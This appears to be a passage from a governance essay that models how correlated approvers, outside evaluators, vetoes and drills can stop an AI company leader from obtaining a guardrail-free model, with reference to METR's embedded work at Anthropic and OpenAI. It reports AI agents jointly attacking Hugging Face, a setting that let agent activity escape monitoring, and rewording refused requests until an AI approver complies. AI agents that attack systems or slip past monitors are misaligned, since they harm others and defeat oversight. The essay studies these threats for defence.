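Using several copies of the same AI model adds much less protection than using several people. The copies have the same training, so an argument that misleads one will usually mislead the others. In the beta-factor model's terms, nearly all their failures share a cause, so five copies are hardly better than one. A leader can also keep rewording a refused request until it succeeds. If each version has an independent 1% chance of getting through, she has a 95% chance of success after 300 attempts. A human approver would become suspicious long before then, but an AI system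 that starts afresh each time would have no sign of the earlier requests unless the company gave it a record of them.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is some evidence that many AI agents can fail together. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in OpenAI's test joined the attack. Those agents had exchanged messages, so they may have influenced one another as well as shared the same weaknesses. About 500 did not take part, which suggests that the agents' failures were far from perfectly correlated. But nobody had ordered the attack, so the incident cannot show how the agents would have responded to an improper order from a chief executive.

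Instead of persuading the AI approver, a leader could order a version without guardrails, or replace the approver with a model secretly loyal to her. The approver's refusals are therefore only as dependable as the controls on who may retrain or replace it. As long as people operate those controls, their willingness to refuse her still matters.

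## Making checks more independent

In the model of five approvers, the chance that they all go along with an improper order stays at 10% or higher however many approvers are added, because a common cause persuades all of them one time in ten. The right remedy depends on the cause. An approver who owns no shares has no financial reason to approve an order that would raise the share price, but he may still believe a false statement about what the lawyers said.

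### An approver from outside

Suppose the company replaces one of the five with an outsider who works for somebody else. He too would go along 20% of the time, but his decision has nothing to do with the mood inside the company. On a bad occasion the four insiders all sign, and the outsider signs one time in five. The chance that all five go along falls to about 2%:

0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)⁴) ≈ 0.020

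With two outsiders and three insiders, it falls to about 0.4%:

0.2² × (0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³) ≈ 0.0040

The outsider can reduce the risk without being braver or more careful than the person he replaces. Even one who went along half the time would cut it to 5%, which no number of extra insiders could do.

In other industries, outside inspectors already work inside the companies they check. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that the US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and that meat companies may not slaughter animals for food unless a federal inspector is present. The meat inspector comes close to an outside approver, because the government employs him and slaughter cannot proceed without him. These examples show that such arrangements are feasible, but not how often inspectors give in to pressure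 from the company.

At an AI company, the outsider would read each request for a guardrail-free model, question the person who made it, and sign or refuse. Few people know enough to do this well, and many of them have worked for an AI company or hope to. Charnock and colleagues think it would be impractical to exclude everyone with such ties, and recommend that evaluators disclose their ties instead. They also suggest rotating evaluators, so that they don't grow too close to the staff, and making them wait before they join a company they have assessed. Certain senior US bank examiners already have to wait a year before they take paid work from a bank they supervised. But rotation wastes hard-won knowledge of a company's systems, and waiting periods make it harder to recruit evaluators.

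### Outsiders who need the company

An outsider who depends on the company for fees is less independent than assumed in the calculation. Suppose that on half of the bad occasions the chief executive tells the outsider that his contract depends on his signature, and he then always signs. On the other half he still signs 20% of the time. He therefore signs on 60% of bad occasions overall, and the chance that all five go along rises from 2% to 6%. Adding a second outsider who has the same kind of contract and receives the same threat at the same time lowers the chance only to 5.2%, because the fees are now a common cause too. If neither outsider depended on the fees, the chance would be 0.4%.

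Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture raises a concern about independence. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. There is no sign that Accenture has softened a finding, but it could lose much more than an evaluation fee if its relationship with Anthropic went wrong.

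Refusing payment makes an evaluator only partly independent of the company it checks. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but AI companies have given it access to their models and free usage. An evaluator cannot do its work without this access, so a threat to withdraw it can have the same effect as a threat to stop paying.

The outsider would be more independent if companies paid into a common fund whose managers chose him and set his pay. No single chief executive could then cut off his income. The fund would still need money from the industry, and its managers could become timid if several large companies threatened to leave together.

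### Pay and tenure for control staff

Some approvers have to be employees, because the company needs people who know its systems and are there every day. The company can weaken the financial cause by paying these approvers in cash rather than equity and appointing them for a fixed term that only the board can end. In the earlier example, reporting cost the engineer $1.2 million on average, all of it in equity. A colleague without equity would lose only her salary until she found another job. If her contract guaranteed pay for the rest of the term, she would lose almost nothing.

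Paying ten people in cash instead of equity would be cheap for a large AI company. A typical equity package at OpenAI in 2023 was reportedly worth $2 million over four years, so replacing ten of them would cost about $5 million a year.

The evidence is better for tenure than for cash pay. The study of unemployment benefits suggests that people report more when they can afford to lose their jobs, while the studies of employee equity have conflicting results.

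Neither measure changes what approvers believe. Suppose money causes half of the bad occasions, and a shared faith in the chief executive's judgment causes the other half. Paying one approver in cash cuts the chance that all five go along from 10% to about 5.6%. Paying all five in cash cuts it only slightly further, to 5%, because their shared faith still sways them. After paying one approver in cash, a company would gain more by finding an approver who doesn't share that faith than by paying the other four in cash.

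The board should also hire these people itself, because fraud has been linked to chief executives who appointed many of their senior colleagues. But protected tenure may make it hard for the board to remove an approver who is lazy or who refuses everything.

### Approvers drawn by lot

If the company draws approvers at random only after the leader has filed a binding request, she can't choose people she knows to be compliant. A draw requires a larger pool of trained approvers, so more people learn about sensitive work.

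However, drawing the signers by lot from among insiders doesn't reduce the risk from a common cause. On a bad occasion, any five insiders will sign, so the risk stays at 10% whichever five the company draws.

Adding outsiders to the pool of approvers helps, but less than reserving a place on each panel for one. Suppose that 20 of 100 eligible approvers are outsiders, who decide independently of the insiders and of each other. A random panel of five will include one outsider on average, but about a third of panels will include none. The chance that everyone on a random panel goes along is about 4%, twice as high as when every panel has exactly one outsider. A company should therefore draw the insiders and the outsider separately.

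Inspectors can also visit at random times. Charnock and colleagues note that nuclear safeguards inspectors and food inspectors arrive unannounced, which leaves a company less time to tidy its records or prepare its staff. Surprise visits would be harder to arrange at an AI company because outsiders need vetting and secure laptops before they can see much. An evaluator who already works in the building avoids most of that difficulty.

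### Separate judgments and first-hand evidence

An information cascade can't start if each approver records a decision before seeing anyone else's. He should write down his reasons too.

The approvers can still talk afterwards, and their notes would help bring out facts that only one of them knows. Anyone who then changes a refusal to an approval should have to explain why in writing. This takes time, and it helps little if the chief executive has already spoken to each approver alone or if all the approvers want the order to succeed.

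Separate judgments also fail when all five rest on the same false statement. Somebody has to check the statement at its source, and naming that person works better than hoping one of the five will do it. If one person checks 90% of the time and tells the others what he found, a false claim gets past them 10% of the time, compared with 17% in the earlier example of five approvers who each checked 30% of the time. The checker should ask the lawyers himself, in writing, and not accept a copy of their answer from the chief executive's office.

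Direct access helped METR find a flaw in the system that monitors Anthropic's AI agents. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at the company testing the system. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that changing a single setting caused the system to mislabel an agent's activity, which then escaped monitoring. METR said the flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator who had only read Anthropic's own description of the system would probably have missed it. Evaluators need access to people as well as systems, because a chief executive's purpose, unlike a technical flaw, may exist only in a conversation and leave no trace in the software.

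### A stop that one person can use

When every approver must sign, any one of them can refuse, but the leader may replace him and ask again. Suppose the fifth approver is an outsider, and the leader can try up to three outsiders in turn. If each independently has a 20% chance of agreeing, the leader has a 49% chance of finding one who signs. Her chance of getting all five signatures rises from 2% to 4.9%, or to 8.9% if she can try ten outsiders.

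The company can prevent this by keeping a refusal in force even after the person who made it leaves the role. A single refusal would close the request, and only a body that the leader doesn't control, such as a committee of outside directors, could reopen it. The refusal must also last until that body decides, because if it expired after three days, the leader could get around it by delaying the body's meeting.

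People whose signatures the company doesn't need, such as the staff who watch the access logs, could hold the right too. But every holder may stop legitimate work by mistake. If each wrongly stops 1% of proper requests, five holders will stop about 5% and 100 holders will stop 63%. A few holders are enough if at least one comes from outside the company, because on a bad occasion no insider will use the right.

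### The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. By December, Anthropic had gone much further than OpenAI towards keeping that promise.

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The team's six members have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the team's findings, and METR can publicly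 object to a redaction.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. It also reports that Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. Unlike a bank, Anthropic picks its own examiners. Its other evaluators have fewer rights than METR. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

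METR has shown that it will contradict a company that gives it access. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A single public disagreement is better evidence of independence than contractual assurances, though disputing a risk report is much milder than accusing a chief executive.

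OpenAI announced its programme of embedded assessments on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, by OpenAI, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR's first assessment covers only misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Transluce has six weeks to examine certain alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so its work looks more like consulting than oversight. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at the company and may explain publicly what limits it worked under.

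Some of OpenAI's terms would seriously hinder exposing an improper order. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams and can choose which staff they speak to. Suppose an engineer discovers that the chief executive is misusing a model and wants to tell Apollo. If he isn't on the list of approved contacts, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with him, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Even if he is on the list, Apollo can publish what he says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo is allowed to disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which could at least alert a careful reader.

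OpenAI responds that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. A company has a fair reason to keep unverified remarks out of a public report, but the rule that does this also makes the assessors a poor channel for anyone with a secret about the leadership. Korbak and colleagues, the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, warned in October that the company might use their dismissals to justify narrower access for outside auditors. The November terms are narrower than the September promise, though that doesn't prove that OpenAI used the dismissals to justify the change.

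The evaluators don't approve individual requests at either company, so they can't take the outsider's place in the five-approver calculation. They can only expose an order that has already gone through, or deter a leader who fears exposure. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months. But a leader who needed a model without guardrails for a week could finish using it before the next report.

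### Directors, trustees and auditors

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the board, can delay a model's release until the company meets certain safety conditions, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. This power might never apply to a chief executive who wants a model for her own secret use, because she isn't releasing it. The directors would also have to learn of her order, and outside directors depend heavily on executives for information. Even if they used their legal powers, they could still lose, as the board did in November 2023.

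Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is one step further from daily decisions and doesn't sign individual requests. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. They elect some of the company's directors and would in time elect a majority. They are better protected from the chief executive than a committee she helped to select. However, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the rules without the trustees' consent, so the trustees are less protected from people who share an interest in the company's value. The trustees could help to replace a board that tolerated misconduct, but only after somebody told them about it.

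Charnock and colleagues quote an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large AI developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance with its rules on safety frameworks. A company can't lawfully skip the audit, but it chooses the auditor and presumably pays them. If the company's framework includes approval rules, the auditor could examine past requests for approval. If one request in 1,000 were improper, a random sample of 50 would have only a 5% chance of including it, so the auditor would do better to read every request from the company's leaders.

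Some checks don't depend on the company's choice. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. OpenAI didn't select him and can't dismiss him, but he sued months after the harm.

| Check | Who appoints it? | Who pays? | Where does it get information? | Who can end or replace it? | Can it block an action? |
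|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR takes no fee | Internal systems and staff, with some areas closed | Anthropic, by ending the access | No |
| Assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR takes no fee; the others' terms may differ | Agreed material and approved staff | OpenAI, by not renewing | No |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board | OpenAI, if members receive fees | Mostly executives | The board | Yes, for releases |
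| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees | Trustees hold no equity | Mostly Anthropic | A large majority of shareholders could change its rules | Only through the directors it elects |
| Auditor under Illinois law | The company | The company | Mostly company records | The company, by choosing another | No |
| California's attorney general | Voters | The state | Investigation and the courts | Voters | Only if a court agrees |

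No row describes a person who sees an internal request before it takes effect, can stop it, and is someone the company doesn't appoint and can't replace. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't fill this gap. Its signatories pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but the pledge is voluntary, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess.

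### Security, delay and abolition

Every outsider who learns a company's secrets could leak or sell them. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators who work on site see more sensitive material, some of it by accident. They recommend company-managed laptops, access limited to the task, activity logs and a waiting period before an evaluator joins a competitor. They argue that, with strong enough restrictions, an evaluator could in some respects be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to move straight to a rival.

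An outside approver needs even less access than an evaluator. He has to see the request and the evidence for it, but he doesn't need a copy of the model or the credentials to release it. If a foreign government bribed him, he could reveal what he had read, block legitimate work or sign an improper request. He still couldn't release the model alone, because a release needs four other signatures.

Delay is a more serious problem. During a cyberattack, a security team may need a guardrail-free model within minutes, and the outsider may be asleep. The company could have several outsiders on call, approve routine tests in advance, and require no outside signature for steps that reduce danger, such as shutting a model down. It could also allow emergency access for a few hours and notify the outsider and the board automatically. But a leader can call any request an emergency, and a few hours may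 be enough to copy a model. Emergency access should therefore cover only uses that the board has listed beforehand, and it should never allow copying.

Weak controls also cause delays. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI as writing that the Hugging Face incident had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A veto over a few dangerous actions would probably slow a company less than one such incident, though extending it to everyday engineering would be intolerable.

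A determined leader might abolish the arrangement. Davidson and colleagues note that some safeguards, such as government oversight, can't be removed by any one person. For example, a chief executive who can replace her auditor still can't repeal Illinois's audit requirement. A company can give a private arrangement some of the same protection. For instance, the outsider's contract could require 90 days' notice and oblige the company to tell the board and a regulator as soon as anyone tries to end it. The leader could still get rid of him, but she would lose the speed and secrecy that a concealed plan needs.

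A leader may be able to weaken a check without abolishing it, by narrowing what it covers or allows. OpenAI turned Altman's promise of employee-like access into short projects with approved contacts, but kept the word "embedded". A board that wants to protect a check should therefore put the check's scope, access to staff and right to publish in writing, and treat a cut to any of them as it would the dismissal of the people doing the checking.

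### How a board can test independence

A board can start by recording facts that don't require it to judge anyone's motives: who appointed each approver, who can dismiss them, what equity they hold and, for outsiders, what share of their income comes from the company. These facts reveal some of the influences that approvers share, but not friendship or shared beliefs.

Records of past refusals add evidence about how approvers behave. They should show who refused, whether the leader then asked someone else, and what happened to the career of the person who refused. A record without refusals is hard to interpret, because the approvers may have gone along with improper requests or may never have received any.

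Drills remove that ambiguity. The board could have someone send the approvers a request that appears to come from the chief executive and clearly breaks the rules, after making sure that no real release can follow. The experiment in which a stranger telephoned hospital nurses was in effect such a drill.

If the approvers record their decisions separately, the board can also learn whether they tend to fail on the same requests. In 50 drills with improper requests, an approver who goes along 20% of the time would sign about ten. A second approver would sign about two of those ten if he decided independently, but five or six with the common cause from the model. Waiting for all five approvers to fail at once would take much longer. The board would need 29 drills without such a failure to rule out a 10% rate with 95% confidence, and 149 to rule out a 2% rate.

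The timing of the drills matters as much as their number. In the model, all five insiders go along with only one in 59,049 requests on ordinary occasions, so a board that tested them only in quiet weeks would find almost nothing wrong. The board should also test them just before a major launch, during a share sale, or when a rival seems about to overtake the company.

Approvers who suspect that an order is a drill will probably refuse it more readily, so the results are likely to overstate how often they would refuse a real improper order. Too many drills may also make them distrust the board. But regular drills help an approver who receives a real improper order, because he can refuse it and tell the chief executive that he took it for a test.

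A staff survey is cheaper but provides much weaker evidence, because the same experiment suggests that people tend to overestimate their readiness to refuse. Employees may also doubt that their answers are anonymous, or give the answer they think a loyal colleague would give. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, it found that a survey about model use provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the survey's small sample and how it framed its questions. Even if each approver answers accurately, a survey can't show whether they would all comply on the same day.
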